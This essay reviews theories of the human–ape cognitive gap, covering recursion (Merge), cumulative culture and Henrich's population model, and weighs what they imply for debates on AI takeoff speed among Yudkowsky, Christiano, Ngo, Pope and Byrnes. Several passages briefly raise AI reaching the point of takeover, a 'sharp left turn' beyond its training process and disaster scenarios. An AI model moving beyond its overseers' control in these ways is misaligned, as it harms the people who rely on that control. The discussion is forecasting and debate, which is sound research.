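The linguist Noam Chomsky and several colleagues attribute the gap to something other animals lack. In *The Faculty of Language*, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch distinguished a broad language faculty, which includes the systems for perceiving and producing speech, from a narrow one that is special to language. They proposed that the narrow faculty "only includes recursion", a procedure that can apply to its own results. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) quote and dispute this claim.

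Chomsky calls the basic operation Merge. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014) explains that Merge takes two items and forms a set. "The" and "apples" become {the, apples}. Merge can then combine this set with "ate" to form {ate, {the, apples}}, and so on without limit. It can also reuse an item from inside a set. From {boys, {eat, what}} it makes {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}, which English speakers pronounce as "what boys eat", leaving out the second "what". An animal with 100 signs that could only combine them in twos would have just 4,950 different pairs, while an animal with Merge could keep forming new combinations from the same signs.

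Bolhuis and colleagues think this capacity appeared suddenly and recently. Humans with modern anatomy existed about 200,000 years ago, but the earliest undisputed symbolic objects, such as pierced shell beads, date from about 100,000 years ago. Technology began to change faster only after that. Children from any population can learn any language, which suggests the capacity has changed little since it appeared.

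Martins and Boeckx (2019) reply in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* that archaeologists no longer see one great leap. Signs of modern thinking appear at different times and places, and archaeologists now attribute some of the relevant artefacts to other human species.

Berwick and Chomsky also make a logical argument for a sudden origin, writing in a 2016 book that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". In their view, a mind either can apply Merge without limit or can't, so half of Merge makes no sense. Martins and Boeckx object that this describes what the operation does, not how many changes in genes and brain circuits it took to build. They point out that half-counting and half-walking on two legs are also hard to imagine, but that this is a poor reason to think a single mutation produced each ability. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology*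 adds that Merge combines several properties of syntax that could exist separately.

Martins and Boeckx suggest that the ability to combine separate items may have evolved before the ability to reuse an item from inside a set. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, answer that unrestricted Merge is simpler than either version alone, because each would need an extra rule to exclude the other. But they agree that many evolutionary steps came before Merge, and say they never inferred the number of steps from the operation's simplicity. The two sides therefore disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Many mutations could have prepared the brain for Merge, and the final one could still have caused a jump in what a mind could do.

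In their book, Berwick and Chomsky also argued that several mutations would not have had time to spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a mathematical model that kept their other assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and an effective breeding population of no more than about 15,000. In the model, a mutation with advantage $s$ gives its carriers $1+s$ times as many children as non-carriers. To spread, it must first occur and then avoid dying out by chance while it is still rare.

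Large advantages are much rarer than small ones. In the model, the share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least $s$ is $e^{-30s}$. In a population of thousands, the chance that a mutation with advantage $s$ spreads from one carrier to everyone is close to $1-e^{-2s/(2+s)}$. These formulas give the following results.

| Advantage $s$ | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading to everyone |
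|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.012 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 1 | about 1 in 11 trillion | 49 per cent |

A mutation that doubles the number of children is about five times as likely to spread as one that raises it by a tenth, but the doubling mutation almost never occurs. When de Boer and colleagues simulated how a population would reach a total advantage of 1, it took several mutations, and nearly every run included one with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. In their model, a population is more likely to get there in a few fairly large steps than in one giant step or many tiny ones.

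The figure of 30 in the first formula is uncertain because it comes from a small set of data on viruses. Nobody has the equivalent data for humans. The virus data suggested 37 to 53, but de Boer and colleagues chose 30 to avoid biasing the result against large mutations. If the right figure for human ancestors were 5, about one beneficial mutation in 150 would double the number of children.

The model also measures a mutation by its effect on reproduction, while the dispute is about its effect on thought. A mutation that raised the number of children by a tenth could still have transformed thought, so de Boer and colleagues have removed an argument for a single mutation without ruling one out. Their model creates a problem for anyone who thinks language evolved for communication. The first person with the mutation would have had nobody to talk to and gained nothing from it, which makes the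 mutation much less likely to spread. Berwick and Chomsky avoid this problem by assuming that Merge first helped people think.

### Knowledge that builds up

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who helped compare children with apes on sixteen tasks, attributes most of the gap to the social learning at which the children excelled. If learners can reproduce an invention reliably, the next generation can start from it and improve it. Over generations, this produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge that no individual could have invented alone. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives the example of bone-tipped arrows from Tierra del Fuego, which took fourteen steps, seven tools, four types of wood and six other materials to make.

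The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a model of when such knowledge grows and when it decays. Suppose a group has $N$ people who differ in their skill at making nets, and every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Most copies are worse than the original. The typical copy falls short by $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how widely the copies vary. Occasionally, a lucky mistake or a successful experiment makes a learner better than the person they copied.

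The best person in the group is better than average by $\beta \ln N$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Copying that person imperfectly loses $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ on average. Subtracting the loss from the gain shows how much the group's mean skill changes each generation:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

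Mean skill holds steady when the population size is $N = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. This break-even population is about 83 for a skill with an $\alpha/\beta$ of 5, and it rises for harder skills, to about 616 at a ratio of 7 and about 1,674 at a ratio of 8. The table shows the change in mean skill per generation, in units of $\beta$.

| Learners ($N$) | $\alpha/\beta = 5$ | $\alpha/\beta = 7$ | $\alpha/\beta = 8$ |
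|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.51 | −2.51 | −3.51 |
| 83 | 0.00 | −2.00 | −3.00 |
| 616 | +2.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | +2.48 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +3.87 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

If the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the hardest skill starts to decline while the two easier ones keep improving, but more slowly. Henrich thinks something like this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people on the mainland had most of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had become rarer over several thousand years and then disappeared, but stone tools had become somewhat finer. Henrich assumes that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else, so his model doesn't need a mental difference to explain the large difference in technology.

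A small improvement in learning can have the same effect as a larger population. In a group of 300, a skill with a ratio of 6.3 declines by 0.02 per generation. If slightly better copying lowers the ratio to 6.2, the skill improves by 0.08 per generation. After a hundred generations, mean skill has fallen by about 2 units in the first case and risen by about 8 in the second.

In the equation, the rate at which skill changes passes smoothly through zero at the break-even point. A group just above that point improves very slowly and differs from a group just below it only in its long-run direction. As skills become more elaborate, they usually become harder to copy. This raises $\alpha$, so progress slows and eventually stops unless the group grows or finds better ways of teaching. Better tools might feed more people, who would then improve the tools further. Henrich acknowledges that population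 and technology affect each other, but his model leaves this feedback out.

Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skills vary and how selectively people choose whom to copy. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, points out that Henrich's learners can copy anyone in the population. In Baldini's own model, the number of people each learner knows and the accuracy of copying usually matter more than total population. If everyone chooses from only 50 acquaintances, it matters little whether the rest of the population is 1,000 or 100,000. But Henrich defined $N$ as the number of learners who interact, so this criticism weakens explanations based on census numbers more than it weakens the mechanism itself.

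The Tasmanian evidence is also in dispute. Tasmanians seem to have stopped eating fish about 3,800 years ago, but one researcher has suggested that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replies that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. Other critics doubt that population size explains the loss of tools at all.

Even if Henrich is right about how culture accumulates, accumulation may not be what separates humans from other animals. Morgan and Feldman compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents influence offspring without changing their genes, and concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans (*Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, 2024). Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes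 human culture unique?*, 2024).

Morgan and Feldman propose that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Other systems accumulate changes until they run into limits, but human culture "never has to stop", Morgan says in SciTechDaily. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, human culture also covers a constantly growing range of activities, while animal cultures affect only a few behaviours, such as courtship and feeding.

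This describes the modern world better than it describes most of human history. If Henrich is right about Tasmania, a human culture can lose complex tools and not recover them for thousands of years. The open-endedness of human culture would then depend on favourable conditions. A difference in degree could produce this apparent difference in kind, if people learned just well enough for each improvement to make the next one easier.

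### Individual minds or groups

Culture may also change how individuals think. In a commentary on the article by Penn and colleagues, the psychologist Gary Lupyan suggested that language and other external symbols turn modest differences between humans and apes into a difference in kind. He cited experiments in which young children saw three objects of different sizes. The children could find the same relation among new objects only when they heard the original three called "daddy", "mommy" and "baby". A patient with severe difficulty naming things reasoned about relations much as four- and five-year-olds do, and labels helped the patient too.

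Penn argues that culture can't fully explain the gap between humans and apes. Chimpanzees who learn symbols don't become better at using tools or reasoning about causes, and people who lose language through brain damage still think in distinctively human ways. Culture is also limited among wild chimpanzees, who can copy each other but tend to stick with the first technique they learn. Penn thinks people needed human causal reasoning before they could have human culture.

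Penn is clearly right that human and ape brains must differ at birth, because apes raised and taught by humans don't learn as children do. Lupyan agrees, and thinks the inborn advantages may be quantitative improvements in abilities such as memory, imitation and shared attention. He also asks what would become of a child who survived alone on a desert island.

If brain size explains the gap, the child would be cleverer than an ape, but individual minds would show a jump only if a threshold lies between ape and human neuron numbers. If Merge explains it, the child would have a mental operation that no ape has, even with nobody to talk to. That would be a jump in an individual mind, though its effects might take thousands of years to appear. If cumulative culture explains it, the child might not differ much from other great apes. The jump would be in what groups achieve, and individuals would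 gain from it only by growing up in a group with that culture.

Nobody can run this experiment, and the archaeological record is a poor substitute. A long delay between modern anatomy and symbolic objects could mean that Merge arrived late, or that culture built up slowly. The scattered appearance of those objects fits the cultural explanation somewhat better, since small groups can invent things repeatedly and lose them again. Both causes may also have contributed. As brains gradually grew larger, people could have become slightly better at copying each other, until groups began to gain more knowledge than they lost.

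## What human evolution implies for AI

People who forecast AI from the human–ape gap usually care more about how quickly the gap opened and how little it took than about what caused it. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* calls evolution the usual evidence for discontinuous AI progress. The argument has four steps.

1. Evolution made a small change to the brain of an ape.
2. General ability then rose enormously.
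3. The space of possible minds therefore contains small changes that bring very large returns.
4. AI developers may therefore come across one, and AI would then improve suddenly.

The first two steps are claims about the past. Human groups certainly became far more capable than groups of apes, but it is less certain how much more capable individual minds became. The last step is only that developers may find such a change, which few people would deny. A forecast also requires estimates of how likely they are to find one and how much of the gain would arrive at once.

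Yudkowsky tried to draw a more exact conclusion from the human case in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he describes its method as using a historical observation to set a lower bound on the curve that relates inputs to outputs. For example, six million years of ordinary natural selection and roughly three times a gorilla's neurons were enough to produce a species that builds nuclear reactors, so the gains in intelligence between ape and human can't all have required a thousand times more input than the one before. This rules out some pessimistic views about how hard intelligence is to improve, but a lineage that improved steadily for six million years would satisfy the same lower bound.

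### What evolution selected for

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that evolution and AI developers select for different things. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, quotes the reply at length and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument".

A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities must overlap somewhat with what chimpanzees need, or humans would never have evolved, but natural selection did not favour them for their own sake. Christiano therefore wouldn't be surprised if simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at all of them. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness. They adopt simple changes that make a system more useful when they find them, so usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did in human evolution.

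Christiano adds that evolution can start selecting for a skill quite suddenly, when a change in an animal's way of life makes the skill much more useful. He accepts that something similar often happens inside a single neural network during training, but he doesn't expect it to happen in AI research as a whole. Evolution also doesn't select for skills because they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from teaching the next generation, even when their group gains a great deal.

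If Christiano is right, human fitness should not have jumped when human intelligence did. There is weak support for this in the small effective breeding population that models of language evolution assume for early modern humans, which doesn't look like a species that had suddenly become far better at surviving. (The number of people alive could have been much larger, since an effective population leaves out many of them.)

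People who share some of Yudkowsky's worries also accept that evolution and AI development differ. Max Harms, commenting on an exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with the philosopher Will MacAskill that the comparison is informative but of limited value. Harms thinks the most basic difference is that evolution "wasn't trying".

Christiano also gives an upper limit on how much anyone can learn from the human case. Let $p$ be the probability that humans would have risen abruptly even if intelligence has no special tendency to jump, because of evolution's shifting target. If intelligence does tend to jump, the probability of an abrupt rise is at most 1. So the human case can strengthen the odds in favour of jumps by this much at most:

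$$\frac{P(\text{abrupt rise} \mid \text{intelligence tends to jump})}{P(\text{abrupt rise} \mid \text{it does not})} \le \frac{1}{p}$$

If someone starts out giving jumps a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, the human case can raise this to at most 33 per cent when $p$ is 0.5 and at most 71 per cent when $p$ is 0.1. Christiano thinks the difference in targets is a much simpler explanation than a special property of intelligence, which suggests a fairly high $p$. Yudkowsky answers that theories designed to excuse the few contrary data points often have a low prior probability. Neither gives a number for $p$, and there is no obvious way to measure it.

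### One change, many domains

Yudkowsky agrees that evolution didn't select either species for general intelligence, and that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers do select for it. But he thinks we can also learn something from the human case about the design of minds that doesn't depend on what evolution selected for.

Yudkowsky argues that natural selection works by adding genes, and that it did not add very many between apes and humans. The existing genes had all been selected for solving an ape's problems, yet humans can learn everything needed to build a reactor. If each of the sciences involved had needed its own set of genes, there would have been far too few. He concludes that there must be small changes that open many domains at once, where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

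Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance. He says Christiano acknowledges that progress was abrupt under evolution, notes that conditions are now different, and then assumes smooth progress by default without deriving any curve for AI. This complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to Yudkowsky. We can't infer how much half of a small change would have been worth to someone who wanted it from the fact that the whole change opened many domains. Yudkowsky also says evolution's path didn't lead through creatures that were 95 per cent as general as humans and had 10 per cent of the impact, but the creatures we would need to study to test this claim are extinct.

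Christiano expects general AI to arrive early and to be less capable than a human at first. If generality is very useful, developers will accept slow or expensive systems to get it. Yudkowsky calls this view "very plausibly true" but denies that a slow takeoff follows, because an exciting but weak result might attract a hundred times more compute, and nobody has shown that the next stage would then take years. When an AI became general, it could also have abilities that primates lacked when they began to think deeply, such as writing computer code, doing exact arithmetic and accessing its own design.

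Christiano also asked Yudkowsky why a self-contained group of AI systems would make almost no progress and then suddenly make very rapid progress. Yudkowsky compared this to asking someone to predict how much *Homo erectus* would contribute to global warming. He thinks some processes have no noticeable effects until they are far enough along, so measuring their early stages gives little warning.

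### When does general intelligence start to pay?

Later in 2021, Yudkowsky tried to show that a jump could happen even if natural selection behaved like a good investor. He asked Christiano to think of general intelligence as something brains produce and stockpile. A small stockpile doesn't help much with running. Humans still couldn't travel faster than a cheetah a thousand years ago, and they couldn't until they had accumulated enough intelligence to build machines.

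An investor who owned the cheetahs, wanted them to run faster, and could copy any rival's successful ideas would work on muscles and tendons. The investor might envy falcons, but would have no reason to copy humans until very late. Similarly, AI developers could put their money into specialised systems because those are more useful, while a less profitable line of research moves towards general intelligence. On this view, selecting for usefulness doesn't guarantee smooth progress, because general intelligence may not be especially useful until it is nearly powerful enough to take over.

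The first of Christiano's two answers is that the comparison leaves out the most important use of AI. A general AI that runs a factory robot badly might still be good enough to replace some of the people who design robots or conduct AI research. Evolution had no equivalent, because an early human could not help natural selection design better cheetahs. Christiano therefore expects general AI to attract heavy investment years before it becomes dangerous.

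Large brains may also be useful early on, even for physical tasks. Christiano thinks humans already control their bodies better than almost any other animal. He predicted that a human brain adapted to an elephant's body would beat a real elephant in a fight without tools. He admitted that he knows little about the subject and zoologists might disagree. Nobody has measured the value of an early human brain in this way, so the argument rests mostly on intuition.

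Yudkowsky's cheetah example is a better challenge to Christiano than the original chimpanzee comparison, because it allows for an investor who selects deliberately. But the example applies to AI only if companies neglect general AI, and they already sell general-purpose language models for writing, translation and programming. It could still apply if these models lack the kind of generality that matters. In 2021 Yudkowsky described the generality of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, as "weirdly shallow".

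### Could apes easily have evolved culture?

Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two questions: whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes they could make to AI. He puts his confidence at 50 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second, but warns that both are very hard to define precisely.

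Ngo separates cultural skills (such as language, imitation and teaching) from general cognitive skills (such as memory) and social skills (such as recognising faces). He considers three explanations for why other species lack advanced cultural skills, and gives each a rough probability of being the most important.

| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability | Implication for AI |
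|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40 per cent | Usefulness could rise abruptly even if developers always select for it |
| The skills would be useful, but evolution did not select for them directly | 45 per cent | Developers who do select for such skills should see smoother progress |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human general and social skills | 15 per cent | AI could gain new skills quickly once it has the prerequisites |

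To support the first explanation, he cites work suggesting that culture becomes much more valuable as copying becomes more accurate. Suppose each learner has a probability $c$ of copying a skill correctly, and the chain ends at the first failure. The expected number of attempts is $1/(1-c)$, which is ten at 90 per cent accuracy and twenty at 95 per cent. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore double how long a skill survives.

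This relation is non-linear but has no threshold, since the chain doubles in length each time the error rate halves. One reader also pointed out that it is easier to teach someone to catch a fish than to build a house. Because skills differ in difficulty, the number of teachable skills could rise gradually even if each skill suddenly became teachable at some level of accuracy. Ngo accepted this, but thought accuracy would matter more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

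The second explanation fits Christiano's reply best. The first speaker has nobody to talk to, listeners need a reason to trust speakers, and speakers need a reason to share what they know. Ngo is not entirely convinced, because animals have evolved other forms of cooperation despite similar obstacles, perhaps starting among relatives. But he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

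The third explanation is that some skills look simple only in a mind that is ready for them. Human infants, for instance, learn language very easily, perhaps because of abilities that evolved earlier for other purposes. If AI is similar, developers could select for usefulness at every stage and still see some abilities appear suddenly.

Ngo suggests a thought experiment that shows the disagreement more clearly, in which people breed monkeys for any sign of progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys build one. Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in human history, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

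Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Ngo that there must have been simple changes that made apes better at accumulating culture, since otherwise humans probably wouldn't have evolved. He agrees with Christiano about the monkeys, at least if the breeder can reward early signs of intelligence and culture. He thinks Ngo was wrong to treat the lack of culture in apes as a failure of evolution. He asked whether a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours would have more children. If it wouldn't, natural selection would not have favoured the extra culture.

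Shah imagined himself as a physicist who, after years of study, needs some abstract algebra and learns it very quickly because he has practiced so much mathematics. A graph of his ability in algebra would have a sharp jump, but a graph of his ability in physics would not. It would be odd to blame the jump on a mistake in how he learned algebra, because he hadn't been trying to learn it. If he had aimed at algebra from the start, his progress in it would have been gradual.

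### Would developers overlook a simple change?

Even if evolution overlooked something simple, AI researchers could do the same. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, but which later turned out to be very powerful. He also suspects that nobody would have predicted that cultural learning could hugely benefit chimpanzees before seeing any species that had it. AI researchers have the human example to copy, but they still understand very little about how human intelligence works.

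Overlooking an idea matters more if it becomes more valuable in the meantime. Ngo points out that AI depends on compute, which becomes exponentially cheaper. If compute and insight are substitutes, growth in compute will make up for a missing idea and smooth out progress. But if they are complements, an idea discovered late will be combined with more compute and could cause a larger jump.

Suppose performance equals compute, which grows from 10 to 100 while an idea goes unnoticed. If the idea and compute are substitutes, the idea might add 50 whenever someone finds it, which multiplies performance by six at the start but only by 1.5 at the end. If they are complements, the idea might double performance, adding 10 at the start or 100 at the end. On an exponential trend, both doublings represent the same number of years of progress. A later discovery produces a larger jump in years only if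 the idea multiplies performance by more when there is more compute. Ngo thinks AI has probably moved from substitutes towards complements, though he is very uncertain. Ordinary complements, as in the doubling example, would not be enough to make a late discovery more discontinuous.

Ngo also questions whether developers select for usefulness. Researchers choose the general method, but an automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters, and nobody understands those adjustments very well. The procedure needs a measurable target. GPT-3, for example, learned by predicting text, and its developers hoped that other skills would follow. Ngo calls the mismatch between the training target and the desired skills "capabilities misspecification". If training targets one thing and useful abilities are a by-product, AI developers could be in much the same position as evolution.

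Christiano answers that this may be true of individual training runs but has not been true of the field as a whole. Developers compare the finished systems, keep the ones that people find useful and build on them. His answer seems right to me only for abilities that someone tests and uses. An ability that nobody looks for could still build up unnoticed.

Ngo concedes that there is a natural reason to expect AI to become useful smoothly even if developers miss an important idea. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so a system with large gaps in its abilities can still be valuable. A wild animal has no such help, so it has to be competent at everything it needs to do to survive.

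Shah mainly objects that Ngo focuses on the optimiser's skill, when only its target matters. Even if humans were as bad at optimisation as evolution, Shah would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness. He also finds it strange to expect more jumps from less capable researchers, since jumps often come from deep understanding, as they did with nuclear weapons. Ngo replies that researchers can be clever enough to make a breakthrough and still spend years looking in the wrong direction first.

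Another reader combined Ngo's two estimates. If Christiano's reply requires a yes to both questions, and the answers are independent, it has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent chance of being right and an 85 per cent chance of failing. Ngo thinks the questions are closely linked, though. If a yes to the second always came with a yes to the first, the chance of failure would be 70 per cent. Either figure seems to justify a large change of mind, but Ngo reported only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explained that he was discussing an answer to a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that at each level he was less confident that he had the right question.

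### Culture that AI already has

If culture explains most of the human–ape gap, AI may not be able to repeat the jump. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that humans took thousands of generations to accumulate.

The economist Robin Hanson emphasised shared innovations when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008. If progress comes from many improvements that spread between people, a single AI project has little chance of getting far ahead of everyone whose ideas it depends on. As Ngo describes Hanson's position, advanced AI "merely" moves the world onto a steeper exponential curve. Yudkowsky says AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 refuted Hanson's expectations of smooth progress and specialised systems. GPT-3 counts against the idea that every skill needs its own program. But it got its range of skills from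 text that a great many people wrote, which fits an emphasis on shared knowledge.

Quintin Pope made a more detailed case against the analogy in 2023, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point when an AI's abilities start growing much faster than its training process can add them. People who expect one often compare training to evolution. Evolution slowly built human brains, and those brains then learned and invented far faster than genes could change. Pope thinks this speedup happened for reasons specific to evolution.

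He compares evolution with what an animal learns during its life. If a brain adjusted itself once a second for twenty years, it would make about 630 million adjustments, while its genes went through a single round of selection. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans could pass on what they knew, they began to keep a huge amount of learning that would previously have been lost. AI training has no similar loss to eliminate, because it changes the network's parameters directly and developers can copy them.

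One objection to Pope is that saved learning can't fully explain human progress, which also needed other conditions. Pope replies that extra conditions don't weaken his argument, because if sudden progress requires both an unused resource and something else, it can't happen without the unused resource.

AI may have unused resources of its own. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so what it works out in one conversation is lost unless someone stores it or trains a later model on it. In this respect it resembles an animal without culture. In 2021, Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which disaster begins with a technique that looks like only a 20 per cent improvement but allows an AI to keep learning as it runs. However, developers can already save and reuse what models produce, so they need not wait for a single breakthrough to start using this resource.

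Pope's argument is strong if cumulative culture caused the gap. It is weaker if humans crossed a threshold in brain size or gained a new mental operation such as Merge, because the end of wasted learning would then explain only part of the gap, and "no evidence" would be too strong. Pope wrote that "there's no reason to reference evolution at all when forecasting AI development rates", but he later explained that he had two particular patterns of argument in mind. He doesn't rule out rapid progress, and the same essay discusses two fast-takeoff scenarios that don't involve a sharp left turn.

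### An average person and von Neumann

A reader of Christiano's essay proposed a stronger version of the argument that leaves out apes. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size, but he was far better than an average person at developing technology. Culture can't easily explain the difference, since he and the average person both grew up with access to it. If differences this large can arise without a larger brain, an AI might go from ordinary to brilliant with little extra compute.

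Christiano answered that his point about selection still applies, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. What the variation in human ability implies for AI depends on its cause. If most people fall short of von Neumann because of harmful mutations, the variation implies very little, because damage can produce any level of ability between a genius and someone in a coma, and AI developers don't progress by removing random damage from a finished mind. If people differ because their brains make different trade-offs, the variation is informative about human psychology, but it matters for AI only if the trade-offs involve something like compute. He thinks differences in brain size are much too small to explain the variation.

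He also compared intelligence with other abilities. In both chess and explicit calculation, computers took a long time to go from the level of weak human performers to that of the best. People also vary widely in how well they run, lift and memorise, and one small technical improvement wouldn't cover the human range in such skills.

Christiano tried to check this with running speeds. In one half-marathon, a runner four standard deviations above average would be about 50 per cent faster than an average one. The land speed record rose by about 50 per cent six times between 1898 and 1964, from 40 to 450 miles per hour, and each step took between one and 29 years. If information technology improves ten times as fast, AI might go from the level of an average person to that of von Neumann in less than a year. Christiano said the exercise was turning into a parody of itself and admitted that the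 numbers seemed to undermine his point.

He still regarded human variation as weak evidence for jumps. If about half of human abilities cover a large part of the possible range, then finding that intelligence is one of them can at most double the odds, for the same reason as in the formula above. AI could also pass through the human range quickly without a jump, since an AI improving at a constant rate will cross a narrow range quickly.

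### From possible to likely

Christiano's reply depends on the possibility that a simple change to a chimpanzee would make it much better at science, so he doesn't deny that small changes can bring large returns. Most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about the fourth step, which infers a sudden improvement in AI from the existence of such changes. By the time developers who select for usefulness find one of these changes, they may have gained most of its value through weaker versions, or they may gain all of it at once.

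Whether AI could jump suddenly depends on how useful an incomplete version of the change behind the jump would be. If half of the change makes a system somewhat more useful, developers have a reason to adopt that half and improve it. If the change does nothing until it is complete, selecting for usefulness can't guide developers towards it, and the whole gain could arrive at once. Human evolution can't settle which case applies to AI, because natural selection never rewarded the kind of usefulness that AI developers want.

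## Could one missing idea produce the jump?

If general intelligence depends on a single idea, developers might get little from their systems until they find it. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. People can discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps just one. If the technology is also very valuable, each step should bring a large gain. The argument assumes that intelligence, or something close to it, is this simple.

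AI Impacts lists some reasons to think that one missing idea could produce the jump. The comparison with apes suggests that evolution found human intelligence quickly. Some people also think that the mental moves needed to play Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires, given some way to navigate different subjects.

Researchers may already have the idea. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, might need only more hardware and some adjustment. Progress would then probably be continuous, because hardware improves gradually. AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would be using huge amounts of it long before AI reached human level, unless the opportunity were new, for example because someone had just found the right algorithm. A jump is therefore much more likely if the idea is still missing.

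### Universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes how a small change can give a system unlimited reach, which he calls a jump to universality. Number systems are one of his examples. A Roman scribe using only the letters up to M (1,000) needed fifteen characters to write 3,888 and a thousand to write a million. Modern numerals need four digits for the first and seven for the second, because a digit's value depends on its position. With this rule, ten digits are enough to write any whole number.

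Deutsch also discusses two machines designed by Charles Babbage. The Difference Engine was designed to calculate mathematical tables and could do little else. The Analytical Engine, which Babbage never finished, would have followed instructions on punched cards. With enough time and memory, it could have carried out any computation that a modern computer can.

Deutsch thinks human minds are universal too, because people can create explanations of anything that can be explained. In a 2012 essay, he considered it plausible that we need only one more idea to build AGI, though he thought it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

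But universality describes what a system can do in principle, and a universal system can still be slow and weak. The Analytical Engine would have been useless for predicting the weather. Writing twelve as 12 instead of XII saves only one character, and the advantage of positional numerals grows with the size of the number. A mind could likewise have everything it needs for open-ended thought and still lose track after two steps. Its abilities might then improve gradually for a long time after it became universal.

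Deutsch's view also limits how far the jump could go. He argues that humans can in principle understand anything that any other mind can, although an AI could think faster and remember more. The missing idea would put AI in the same category as humans, and any lead would have to come from speed, memory and the number of copies. That lead could still be large from the start if enough hardware were already available.

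### A brain-like method

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden rise to superhuman ability.) Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a new, more brain-like learning method to replace language models, probably in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes thinks this method will need very little further research once it does anything impressive that points towards AGI. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years of work from there to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all fields. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the transition to take two years at most, and it might all happen during a single training run. He also guesses that one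 gaming graphics chip could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million units. Like Yudkowsky, he stresses that one design, small enough to fit in the genome, was enough to learn every science. People can learn to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without any change to that design. Nobody knows how the cortex does this, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

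Byrnes has a separate reason for expecting the last stretch to be short. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which quickly brings them to the level of existing knowledge and then stops helping. A brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding by itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go without human games. If it can do that, Byrnes sees no reason for it to stop there, and developers could also add neurons, speed it up and run many copies. He challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name something that would hold the method back for years after it became impressive.

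The cortex is good evidence that a better learning method exists, but much weaker evidence that people will find it all at once. A method with a short description can still take years to develop. The core of a language model can be explained in a few dozen pages, but developers spent years making such models useful. Evolution also had to build the brain's method from changes that each helped at the time, so the method probably has parts that are useful separately, though one of them could account for most of the gain.

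Developers could also combine an early version of the new method with language models, which would spread its benefits over time. Byrnes replies that early versions will attract little attention because they won't do anything language models can't already do. This is plausible, but it also makes the visible jump smaller, because the better language models become, the more of the new method's improvement happens before it surpasses them. The new method could go from useless to superhuman in a year while the best available AI improved by much less.

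The low compute requirement matters most to Byrnes's argument because it removes the most obvious source of delay. He says he won't defend it in the essay and refers readers to his earlier work. If he is right, thousands of researchers could test such a method on cheap hardware, which should make partial versions of it easier to find. Byrnes can answer that many people have looked for decades without success.

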